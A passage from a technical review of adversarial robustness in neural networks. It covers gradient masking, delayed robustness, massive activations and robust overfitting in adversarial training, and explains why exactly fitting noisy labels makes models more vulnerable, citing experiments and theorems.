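Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), which had a standard accuracy of 81.3%. They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

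Their fuller tests of the same model show how large the error can be. With cross-entropy, PGD left a robust accuracy of 78.94%, and the figure was identical for three step sizes, with and without momentum. When PGD instead maximised the difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one, robust accuracy was between 40.2% and 42.3%. AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. One of the attacks in AutoAttack avoids the problem by maximising a ratio,

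$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.

It is uncertain whether the logits in the 2024 experiments grew this large. Under plain gradient descent, the loss of a linear classifier falls roughly as $1/t$, so after 200,000 steps a typical lead would be around $\log 200{,}000\approx12$, too small to stop PGD. But the experiments used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the weights can keep growing quickly even when the gradients are tiny. There was also no weight decay to limit their growth.

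The batch normalisation result does not rule out masking. Enlarging the weights before a normalisation layer does not change the output, so normalisation removes one way for logits to grow. If the late robustness on CIFAR-10 were partly an artefact of large logits, batch normalisation might reduce it for that reason too.

The attack also had too few steps for the largest radii. For every data set except MNIST, Humayun and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.0156, which can move a pixel by at most 0.156. Two of their six radii were larger, 0.16 and 0.20. If the attack starts at the original image, the robust accuracy at these two radii therefore only measures resistance to perturbations of up to 0.156. Starting from a random point would help, but crossing the full range at radius 0.20, from −0.20 to +0.20, would still take 26 steps. At radius 0.03 the attack could reach the edge in two steps,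 so this objection does not apply there.

The MNIST result is harder to dismiss, because the attack had 100 steps and training included weight decay. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that they followed the 2024 set-up when they trained their own MNIST networks with squared loss, which does not reward ever larger outputs. The result also agrees with Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, in which robust accuracy at larger ℓ2 radii rose during very long training even though the attack did not use cross-entropy.

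An appendix to the 2024 paper reports that robustness to AutoAttack also increased in a run with delayed generalisation, where accuracy on ordinary test inputs rose late. This is evidence that delayed robustness can be real, but it does not test the most surprising result, the delayed robustness of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which generalised early.

### Penalising the Jacobian

If robustness can arrive late in training, it might be possible to make it arrive sooner. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) try to do this by adding the average size of the network's Jacobian on the training data to the loss. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, so when it is smaller, a small change in the image changes the outputs less.

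Their theory describes the best Jacobian of a given size. Suppose that the network has no constant term near an image $x$, and that its Jacobian there has rank one, so that it can be written as $c\,v^\top$. The outputs near $x$ are then $c\,(v^\top x)$, and their relative order cannot change until an attacker makes $v^\top x$ negative. In ℓ2 distance this requires a perturbation longer than

$$\frac{v^\top x}{\|v\|_2},$$

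which is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $x$. For an image with just two pixels, $x=(3,4)$, a Jacobian along $v=(1,0)$ lets an attacker succeed beyond a distance of 3. If $v$ is parallel to $x$, the distance is 5, the full length of the image. Walker and colleagues call a network with such Jacobians aligned, and prove that minimising the training loss under a limit on the Jacobian's size produces alignment, again without constant terms.

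The robustness guarantee holds only inside the linear region that contains $x$. Since a perturbation as large as the image normally crosses many region boundaries, the theorem doesn't show that a real network is this hard to attack.

For the test on photographs, Walker and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,024 images from CIFAR-10 for 36,000 steps (about 9,000 epochs) with batches of 256 images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at radius 4/255. Robustness improved during training with the Jacobian penalty but declined when they used ordinary weight decay instead.

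That decline is important evidence about delayed robustness, even though the experiment was meant to test the penalty. The network had no batch normalisation and trained far past the point of fitting its data, yet it became less robust under a strong attack. The training set was small and the network had no bias terms, so the result does not refute the 2024 experiments. But it does contradict the claim that this kind of training always leads to delayed generalisation or delayed robustness. The network also trained with squared loss, which makes runaway logits unlikely. Robustness on CIFAR-10 rose late in one experiment with cross-entropy and PGD and fell in another with squared loss and AutoAttack, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to say which difference was responsible.

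The evidence that the Jacobian penalty makes networks robust sooner comes mainly from an artificial task. Each input had 40,000 coordinates. The first two were +1 or −1, and their product was the label, while the rest were small random noise. With weight decay alone, a two-layer network first memorised its 400 examples, then generalised, and later became insensitive to extra noise in the irrelevant coordinates. Adding the penalty made that last stage happen much earlier. However, the perturbations were random, and adversarially chosen ones would have been a harder test.

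The paper's largest speed-up was in reaching 85% standard accuracy on MNIST, which took 7.56 times fewer steps for a network that started with unusually large weights. With squared loss, the factor was 1.69.

Earlier work had shown that Jacobian penalties can make networks more robust. Their success here does not show that networks trained without one become robust in the same way. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, weight decay alone produced neither alignment nor lasting robustness.

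### Massive activations

In some trained networks, a handful of the numbers inside a layer are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Fahradyan and colleagues propose that these massive activations cause region migration. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had described them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image transformers, a ResNet-18, and a fully connected network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry large values forward.

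A massive activation can keep a layer's input far from the points where its units switch. The distance from an input $z$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is $|w^\top z+b|/\|w\|$. Suppose one coordinate of $z$ is 1,000 and the rest together have length 10. If a unit has no bias, a weight vector of length 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes 100 and the others add or subtract at most about 10, so the boundary is at least 90 away. Without the large coordinate, the total would be between about −10 and 10, and the boundary could be right next to the input.

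Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation keeps a neighbourhood of the input free of boundaries in every layer. The proof assumes that every unit's weight on the large activation is big enough. It covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalisation layers, so it does not apply directly to transformers.

To test the idea, they set the largest activations in three trained networks to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Removing the large activations made the networks much less accurate, which would have made robust accuracy hard to interpret, so they instead measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stayed the same under attack. ViT Tiny is a small image transformer, and Pythia 160M is a language model with 160 million parameters.

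| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
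| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

This is causal evidence that the large activations keep local complexity low in a finished network. A similar test on an MNIST network supports this, since removing the dominant activation raised the number of regions in a slice of the last layer's input space from 3,083 to 4,558.

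The evidence that massive activations cause robustness is weaker. Zeroing them also damaged the networks, cutting the GPT model's accuracy by more than half, and a damaged network may well change its predictions more easily for reasons unrelated to region boundaries. Random activations are a poor control because removing them did almost no damage. A better control would remove something else that reduces accuracy by the same amount. The experiment also tested only networks that had finished training, so it gives no evidence about how robustness develops during training. The evidence from during training is only a correlation between massive activations, falling local complexity and rising robustness, and Fahradyan and colleagues mostly describe the link to robustness that way.

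Massive activations cannot be the only cause of region migration either. In a fully connected network without residual connections, they appeared in the first layer and faded from layer to layer. Yet plain fully connected and convolutional networks showed both region migration and delayed robustness in the 2024 experiments.

### A stronger attack at much smaller radii

Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy during training, and present the result as evidence against gradient masking. They ran a reduced version, with ten steps instead of the standard 100 and five restarts for each gradient-based attack, and, on images, 2,000 queries instead of 5,000 for Square Attack. The reduced version still includes an attack that ignores the scale of the logits and, on images, one that uses no gradients, so large logits alone would not defeat it.

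However, the radii were far smaller than in 2024. The radius was 0.0025 for both the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the image transformers, which is less than one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The smallest radius in the 2024 experiments and the usual 8/255 are both about 12 times larger. For the MNIST network, the radius was 0.03, a tenth of the usual radius for MNIST. The results are good evidence that robustness to extremely small perturbations increased late in training, but they don't confirm the original finding on CIFAR-10.

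The table also suggests the gain can be modest. If its results use the same radius, more than 60% of ViT Tiny's predictions changed under perturbations too small to alter a pixel by one step. In the results reported in 2024, by contrast, robust accuracy was nearly equal to standard accuracy.

### Pythia during pretraining

The same researchers also studied the Pythia language models, whose developers saved copies at many points during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They attacked the vectors that represent the input tokens (words or parts of words) and counted the next-token predictions that stayed correct. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, massive activations grew, local complexity fell, and robust accuracy rose at about the same time. Models of other sizes followed the same trend. The attack radius for Pythia 160M was 0.001, which can't be compared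 with a radius for pixels because its effect depends on the size of the vectors.

The Pythia models' robust accuracy rose early in pretraining, rather than long after other measures had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the large training set brought the effect forward, as more data had done on MNIST. But these models had not fitted their data. Pythia 160M predicts only about 41% of tokens correctly on text from the collection it was trained on. Its robustness improved while it was still learning to predict ordinary text, so the Pythia measurements provide no evidence about training past the point where a model fits its data.

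## Robust overfitting: adversarial training past its best epoch

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images rises, peaks partway through the run and then falls, even though the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it in every setting they tabulated. In standard training, it is still uncertain whether robustness improves late in the run.

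### A peak, then a decline

They trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a ten-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, but for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 they used a much larger WideResNet-28-10. For ImageNet they further trained robust ResNet-50s that other researchers had published. The table compares the checkpoint that had the highest robust test accuracy with the average of the last five epochs.

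| Data set and attack | Robust accuracy, best → final | Standard accuracy at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% → 68.9% | 88.7% → 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2% → 37.5% | 62.5% → 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

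Robust accuracy fell in all 12 tabulated combinations of data set, norm and training method, including those that used TRADES or a single-step attack. Standard accuracy rose slightly in eight of them and fell in the other four. Robust accuracy fell most on ImageNet, but those figures fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ attack, the natural error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% while the boundary error rose from 29.3% to 38.0%. The network classified slightly more unperturbed images correctly, but the attack could make it misclassify many more of those images.

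Robust test accuracy starts to decline before the network has fitted its attacked training images. At every network width that Rice and colleagues tried, the network misclassified a larger share of these images at the best checkpoint than at the end of training, so that share was still above zero at the best checkpoint. Robust overfitting is therefore not specific to the terminal phase of training, unlike neural collapse.

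Cuts in the learning rate do not fully explain robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy jumped just after the first cut and then declined, but on SVHN, where the initial learning rate was lower, the decline began before any cut. With the ℓ2 attack, it began after only nine epochs. Smoother learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10 made the robust accuracy curves smoother, but accuracy still declined, and it peaked lower than it did after a sudden cut.

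Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a single-step attack stops resisting stronger attacks such as PGD, even on its own training images.

### Early stopping and the gains of later methods

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint from the run. It matched most of the progress that researchers had attributed to new training methods. For example, PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES on the same architecture and against the same attack. The TRADES result had previously looked like a large improvement over PGD training.

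TRADES benefited from early stopping because its public code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence, its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4% under their own, slightly stronger attack. In the robust self-training experiments, PGD training reached 45.8% and TRADES reached 55.4%, and much of that difference probably came from when training stopped. Stopping times may also explain part of the five-point difference between the robust accuracies that *Generalist++* and *Robust Alignment* report for plain adversarial training.

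Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy gives an optimistic estimate, because the test set influences the choice. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on those. The chosen ResNet-18 checkpoint had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so the bias was small.

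Widening the WideResNet from 10 to 20 times the basic width still raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. Final robust accuracy also followed the double-descent pattern as width increased. Although making a network larger and training it for longer both increase its capacity to fit the data, in these experiments larger networks were more robust on new images, while longer training reduced robustness.

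### Labels that no longer suit the attacked images

Adversarial training gives each attacked image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this introduces wrong labels, because a perturbation can make the image more ambiguous or more like another class. If every attacked picture of a cat has a 10% chance of properly belonging to another class, labelling them all "cat" is equivalent to having 10% wrong labels, even if the original data had none.

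They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels when the attack uses the true class probabilities. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M.$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that the label of an unaltered image is right, $L$ limits how fast the true probability of that label changes near the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of that true probability. For small $\varepsilon$, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original label were certain, $q$ would be 1 and the bound would be negative, so the theorem guarantees wrong labels only when some of the original images are ambiguous.

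Their experiments are more persuasive. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked each one once using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set in the standard way. At an attack radius of 16/255, the new network overfitted markedly, whereas a network trained on the original images did not. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise didn't either, even when they set the noise size to 80/255 to make its test error comparable. Altering the images therefore causes overfitting only if the alteration points towards another class.

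The radius of 16/255 is twice the usual one, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. But wrong labels also occur at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of the attacked test images no longer counted as valid examples of their original class. Dong and colleagues also found, as the bound predicts, that robust overfitting weakened at small radii and when they trained only on images that several networks classified confidently.

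If wrong labels are the cause, robust test error should eventually fall a second time, as ordinary test error does in epoch-wise double descent. Dong and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-5 and a constant learning rate, but only after 1,000 epochs of adversarial training. For a medium-sized network, robust test error fell and then rose without recovering, and for a small one it only fell. Rice and colleagues had treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena, but their main runs lasted only 200 epochs. The second fall has limited practical use unless it takes robust test error below its earlier minimum, which early stopping reaches with much less training.

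### Images that the network cannot learn robustly

A network may have to memorise a correctly labelled image if it cannot recognise the features that justify the label. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for such images by training 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of six training methods. They saved each model at its most robust epoch and called a training image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models of that architecture misclassified it. There were 5,217 unlearnable images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. Since the larger network could learn many of the images that ResNet-18 could not, most of these images are probably labelled correctly.

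They then varied the share of unlearnable images in a ResNet-18's training set from 0 to 20% by replacing them with images that all 60 models had classified correctly. Robust test accuracy fell further during training when the set contained more unlearnable images.

Their theory explains this using a two-layer network whose inputs each consist of one informative patch and several patches of random noise. In most inputs the informative patch shows a feature that the network can learn. In a handful it shows another feature, which the network by assumption cannot represent. Training then proceeds as follows:

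1. The network learns the first feature. The inputs that contain it now have a low loss and hardly affect the gradient.
2. The other inputs still have a high loss, so they drive the remaining updates.
3. The network fits at least one of these inputs by memorising its noise.
4. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new input and outweigh the feature that the network learned correctly.

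The robust error on new inputs approaches zero when the training set has no unlearnable inputs, but it is at least about 50% when the training set includes them, even though the test inputs contain only the learnable feature.

However, the training attack in this theory can change only the informative patch, while the test attack can change every patch. The network therefore fails against perturbations that were absent from training. In practice, robust overfitting is a loss of robustness to the same kind of attack used in training, so the theorem leaves part of the phenomenon unexplained.

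### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer a different explanation, that the network discards useful features late in training. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car. While the loss is high, learning to recognise wheels reduces it. Once the loss is low, the unwanted "truck" score makes the loss harder to reduce further, so the network relies more on features that belong to only one class.

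To test this, they measured how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images, and averaged these contributions over each class. If two classes have similar contributions, the network is using the same features for both. In a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, the similarity between classes rose until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, then dropped considerably by the end. The drop was larger for networks trained with larger perturbation radii, which also overfitted more.

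This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Memorising individual images may make a network rely less on shared features. Wei and colleagues also point out that training with softened labels, which give some probability to other classes, preserves both the shared features and the robustness. But the two previous explanations predict the same benefit, because softened labels describe an ambiguous image more accurately and reduce the pressure to memorise an image that the network cannot learn.

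### Sharp minima

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that training at a larger perturbation radius led to sharper minima of the loss. Training is difficult partly because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change which perturbation is worst.

An attack can make the slope of the loss jump where it would otherwise change smoothly. One example is a model with one weight $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when $\theta$ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative. The slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$ therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as $\theta$ rises through zero. If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1.

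These results show how the radius affects the loss, but they don't show that sharpness causes the late decline in robustness. A better test is to train the network to avoid sharp regions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this at each update by perturbing the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then using the gradient at the perturbed weights. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SAM on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW (a version of Adam) and Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix approximately orthogonal so that no direction dominates. The table shows the best and last checkpoints of 100-epoch runs against an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. ViT-B is an image transformer.

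| Optimiser | WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy | WideResNet-34-10, standard accuracy | ViT-B, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 44.1% → 37.2% | 80.0% → 82.5% | 31.0% → 26.2% |
| AdamW | 42.5% → 41.4% | 69.9% → 72.4% | 12.1% → 12.9% |
| Muon | 46.7% → 43.8% | 83.2% → 86.0% | 30.4% → 19.9% |
| SAM | 46.1% → 46.2% | 80.5% → 81.8% | 28.1% → 28.5% |

SAM prevented the decline on both networks. This supports the sharp-minima explanation, although perturbing the weights may also make it harder for the network to memorise individual images. There was no decline with AdamW on ViT-B either, but that network had hardly learned anything. SAM needs two gradient computations per update instead of one, and on ViT-B its best checkpoint was less robust than those of SGD and Muon.

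The same experiments complicate Lee and Chung's account. With SGD, the WideResNet-34-10 lost 6.9 points of robust accuracy and a ResNet-18 lost 4.1, although the larger network has far fewer unlearnable images. A larger network can also memorise more easily, so the number of unlearnable images is not enough to predict how much robust accuracy falls.

Memorisation has the best experimental support of these explanations, because both Dong and colleagues and Lee and Chung changed the training images and observed the effect on overfitting. The other two may describe the same process in different terms, since a network that memorises images it cannot otherwise fit might well end up in a sharper minimum and rely less on shared features.

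### Other remedies

Using a ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues tuned and tested several common remedies for ordinary overfitting. Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last method in the table is robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) |
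| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images with generated labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these methods had a better final result than early stopping. Stronger penalties on the weights stopped the decline, but only by making the network worse throughout training. Extra images raised the peak substantially and removed most of the steady decline, but robust accuracy fluctuated over a range of almost ten points even after the training error had settled. The 59.8% is the highest point of this noisy curve, so part of it may be luck.

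More data should help if the network memorises because it has too few examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute robust overfitting to this shortage. They studied a form of adversarial training that limits the attacker's average perturbation over the whole data set instead of the perturbation of each image. Robust test accuracy still fell shortly after the first learning-rate cut. Their remedy also trains against the possibility that the training sample misrepresents the true distribution. They prove that the resulting training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the adversarial test loss. But the amount of misrepresentation the method must allow for to guarantee this grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the space of images. They cite an estimate that CIFAR-10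 images vary in about 26 independent ways. Covering a 26-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, so the guarantee is of little use with 50,000 images.

Fitting the training set need not be harmful if there is enough data and a strong enough signal. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that both standard and robust test error fell steadily as the number of examples and the strength of the signal increased. However, its CIFAR-10 attack was only 1% as large as the signal. At the usual attack radius, the most practical way to supply more examples is to generate images, which accounts for much of the progress on RobustBench.

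Softened labels can work without extra images. In knowledge distillation, a new network learns to match the probabilities given by a previously trained teacher network. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. Dong and colleagues instead blend the original label with the predictions of an adversarially trained network and set the proportions automatically to minimise the estimated label noise.

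How much distillation reduces robust overfitting depends heavily on the teacher. Lee and Chung used five distillation methods with each of two robust teachers, one very confident about the unlearnable images and the other uncertain about them. With the confident teacher, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points between the peak and the end of training, and finished at 40.7% under AutoAttack. With the uncertain teacher, it fell by only 0.53 points and finished at 50.6%, and standard accuracy was slightly higher too. The two teachers differed in more than their confidence, but the result fits the theory, since a confident teacher's labels are almost the same as ordinary ones. Across a larger collection of public models, the more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. A network's own earlier checkpoint can also serve as the teacher. Using the most robust checkpoint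 reduced overfitting in the new network, while using the last one made it worse.

Another common remedy is to average the weights over the course of training. Wang and Liu report 52.7% robust accuracy with this method, but that figure does not show how much averaging reduces the late decline. Dong and colleagues suggest that averaging works by reducing the influence of label noise.

Early stopping is still necessary with newer optimisers. Yan and colleagues found robust overfitting with Muon as well, and advise using robust accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop. Standard accuracy is a poor guide because it often keeps rising while robustness falls. But stopping early can leave standard accuracy much lower. On a ResNet-18 trained with Muon against the ℓ∞ attack, the most robust checkpoint had 43.9% robust and 78.0% standard accuracy, while the last had 43.7% and 85.7%, so most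 users would prefer the last.

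## Fitting noisy labels exactly

A model that fits a wrong label is wrong at that training point. If an attacker can perturb a new input enough to reach that point, the model fails, even if it is accurate everywhere else. A larger training set puts more mislabelled points within an attacker's reach, so more data can make a model that fits its labels exactly easier to attack.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, every training target contains some random error, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.01. The attacker can reach a square of side 0.02 around each test input, with an area of 0.0004. With 1,000 training points, an average of 0.4 fall inside this square, and the chance of at least one is 33%. With 10,000 points, the average is four and the chance is 98%. If only 10% of the training labels are wrong, it takes ten times as many points to give the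 same chances of reaching a mislabelled one.

When a model fits noisy labels exactly, its error on ordinary inputs can still fall as the training set grows, because the errors can be limited to narrow spikes at the training points. But each new point adds another spike that an attacker can use.

### Wrong labels in classification

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this picture into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose that $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c$ of the data, that each ball has probability at least $q$ and contains a single class, and that a random process flips each training label with probability $\eta$. Once the number of training examples reaches

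$$\frac{1}{\eta q}\log\frac{k}{\text{failure probability}},$$

every ball very probably contains a mislabelled example. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker with radius $2\rho$ can move any input in these balls onto a mislabelled example. Every classifier that fits the training labels exactly then has an adversarial error of at least $c$, whatever its architecture.

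A grid of 10,000 squares of side 0.01 covers the unit square. If each square contains only one class and 10% of the labels are wrong, about 1.2 million examples are enough to make every input vulnerable at radius 0.01, with 95% certainty. In $d$ dimensions a grid this fine has $100^d$ cells, so the theorem is useful only when the data cluster around relatively few points.

In the random-label test by Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 photographs with different labels were still more than three times the usual attack radius apart, so an attack of that size can't turn one photograph into another that has the wrong label. If wrong labels make image networks fragile, each memorised error must affect the network's predictions well beyond the mislabelled image.

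An artificial experiment by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that fitting noisy labels can increase adversarial error while barely affecting ordinary test error. They made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise to one handwritten zero and one handwritten one, flipped some of the labels, and trained a small network. With little Gaussian noise, the images of each digit were so similar that the network could not memorise the flipped labels, and both its ordinary and its adversarial test error stayed low. With more Gaussian noise, the network could fit every label. At the highest noise level, adversarial error jumped over a range of flipping rates while ordinary test error stayed close to zero.

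In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. The network learned the correct labels first. After 20 iterations it separated the correctly labelled images well and had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160, when it had fitted the flipped labels too. Stopping early would therefore have avoided many of the adversarial examples. On the full MNIST data set, Sanyal and colleagues similarly found that adversarial error rose much faster than ordinary error as they randomised more labels.

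A second theorem of theirs separates the effect of fitting the labels exactly from the effect of the data. The inputs lie on a line, and each input's class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. Functions that compute this kind of rule cannot fit flipped labels, and the one with the lowest training error is perfectly accurate and robust. A union of intervals can fit the flipped labels and still have no ordinary test error, but every union that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least 10%, even against very small perturbations.

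Adversarial training reduces memorisation somewhat. In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set, or 9,000 images. A standard network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the random labels would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network had evidently memorised most of the wrong labels too.

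The same resistance to memorisation may explain part of the accuracy lost through adversarial training. A rare kind of cat can be hard to distinguish from a labelling mistake during training, because few other training images support its label. Memorising it helps if the test set contains a similar cat. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-50 had 99.98% training accuracy and 95.25% test accuracy on unaltered images. After adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 1, the figures were 86.03% and 81.62%. The training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong tended to be ones that a network classifies correctly only if it was trained on them. For some pairs of nearly identical training and test images, an adversarially trained network got both wrong and a standard one got both right.

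Training on broad categories can also make a network fragile, even when the labels are correct. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then combined its scores into the data set's broader categories. This network was harder to attack than one trained directly on the broader categories with the same images.

### When ordinary error vanishes and robust error explodes

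In linear regression, the harm from fitting noise can grow without limit. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the minimum-norm solution under the conditions that Bartlett and colleagues gave for benign overfitting. The attacker may add a perturbation of ℓ2 length up to $\alpha$, and the prediction should still match the true output for the original input. If $\hat\theta$ is the fitted weight vector and $R$ the ordinary risk, the robust risk $R_\alpha$ satisfies

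$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|_2^2+R\;\le\;R_\alpha\;\le\;2\big(\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|_2^2+R\big).$$

When the ordinary risk is small, robustness therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the weight vector, and fitting noise can make that vector very long.

The earlier example of benign overfitting had $n=1{,}000$ training examples, ten high-variance directions and 100,000 low-variance ones, and noise added only about 0.02 to the ordinary risk, up to constants. If the two variances are 1 and 0.0001 and the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2=1$, the model has to put large weights on the low-variance directions to reproduce the noise. The squared length of these weights is about $n\sigma^2/T$, where $T=10$ is the total variance of those directions, so it is about 100. A perturbation of length 0.1, about 2% of the length of a typical input, can then add about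 $0.1^2\times100=1$ to the squared error, which is 50 times what the noise adds to the ordinary risk.

Benign overfitting requires $T$ to be small compared with $n$, which also makes $n\sigma^2/T$ large. Hao and Zhang prove that as the data grow, the ordinary risk goes to zero while $R_\alpha/\alpha^2$ goes to infinity, as long as the noise variance does not shrink as fast as $T/n$. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks whose weights hardly move during training.

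Without noise, the fitted vector is a projection of the true one and can't be longer than it, so the robust risk stays bounded. (Donhauser and colleagues showed that an exact fit can still be less robust than a regularised one without noise, but the harm is much milder.)

A ridge penalty would largely solve the problem in this example if the true weights lay in the ten high-variance directions. A penalty of 0.09 reduces the squared length of the noise weights from 100 to about 1 and shrinks the useful weights by only about 9%. But Hao and Zhang show that when the variances and the true weights fall off slowly enough from one direction to the next, no ridge penalty makes both risks small.

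### A lower bound for every close fit

Peng and Yang removed the restriction to linear models. Their bound covers every method that fits noisy targets to within a tolerance $\delta$. The inputs lie in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, with a density that is never very high or very low, and each target is the true value plus Gaussian noise $\xi_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The true function is smooth to degree $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ means smoother. For the hardest such function, the squared error against an attacker of radius $r$ is at least a constant times

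$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\int\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

The first term comes from the attack itself. The true function may have different values at the original and the altered input, and no method can avoid the resulting error. The second is the usual cost of learning from $n$ noisy examples. Only the third comes from fitting the noise. At each location $x$, it takes the training points within the attacker's reach and finds the one with the largest noise. It then subtracts the tolerance, squares what is left, and averages over all locations. (The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero.)

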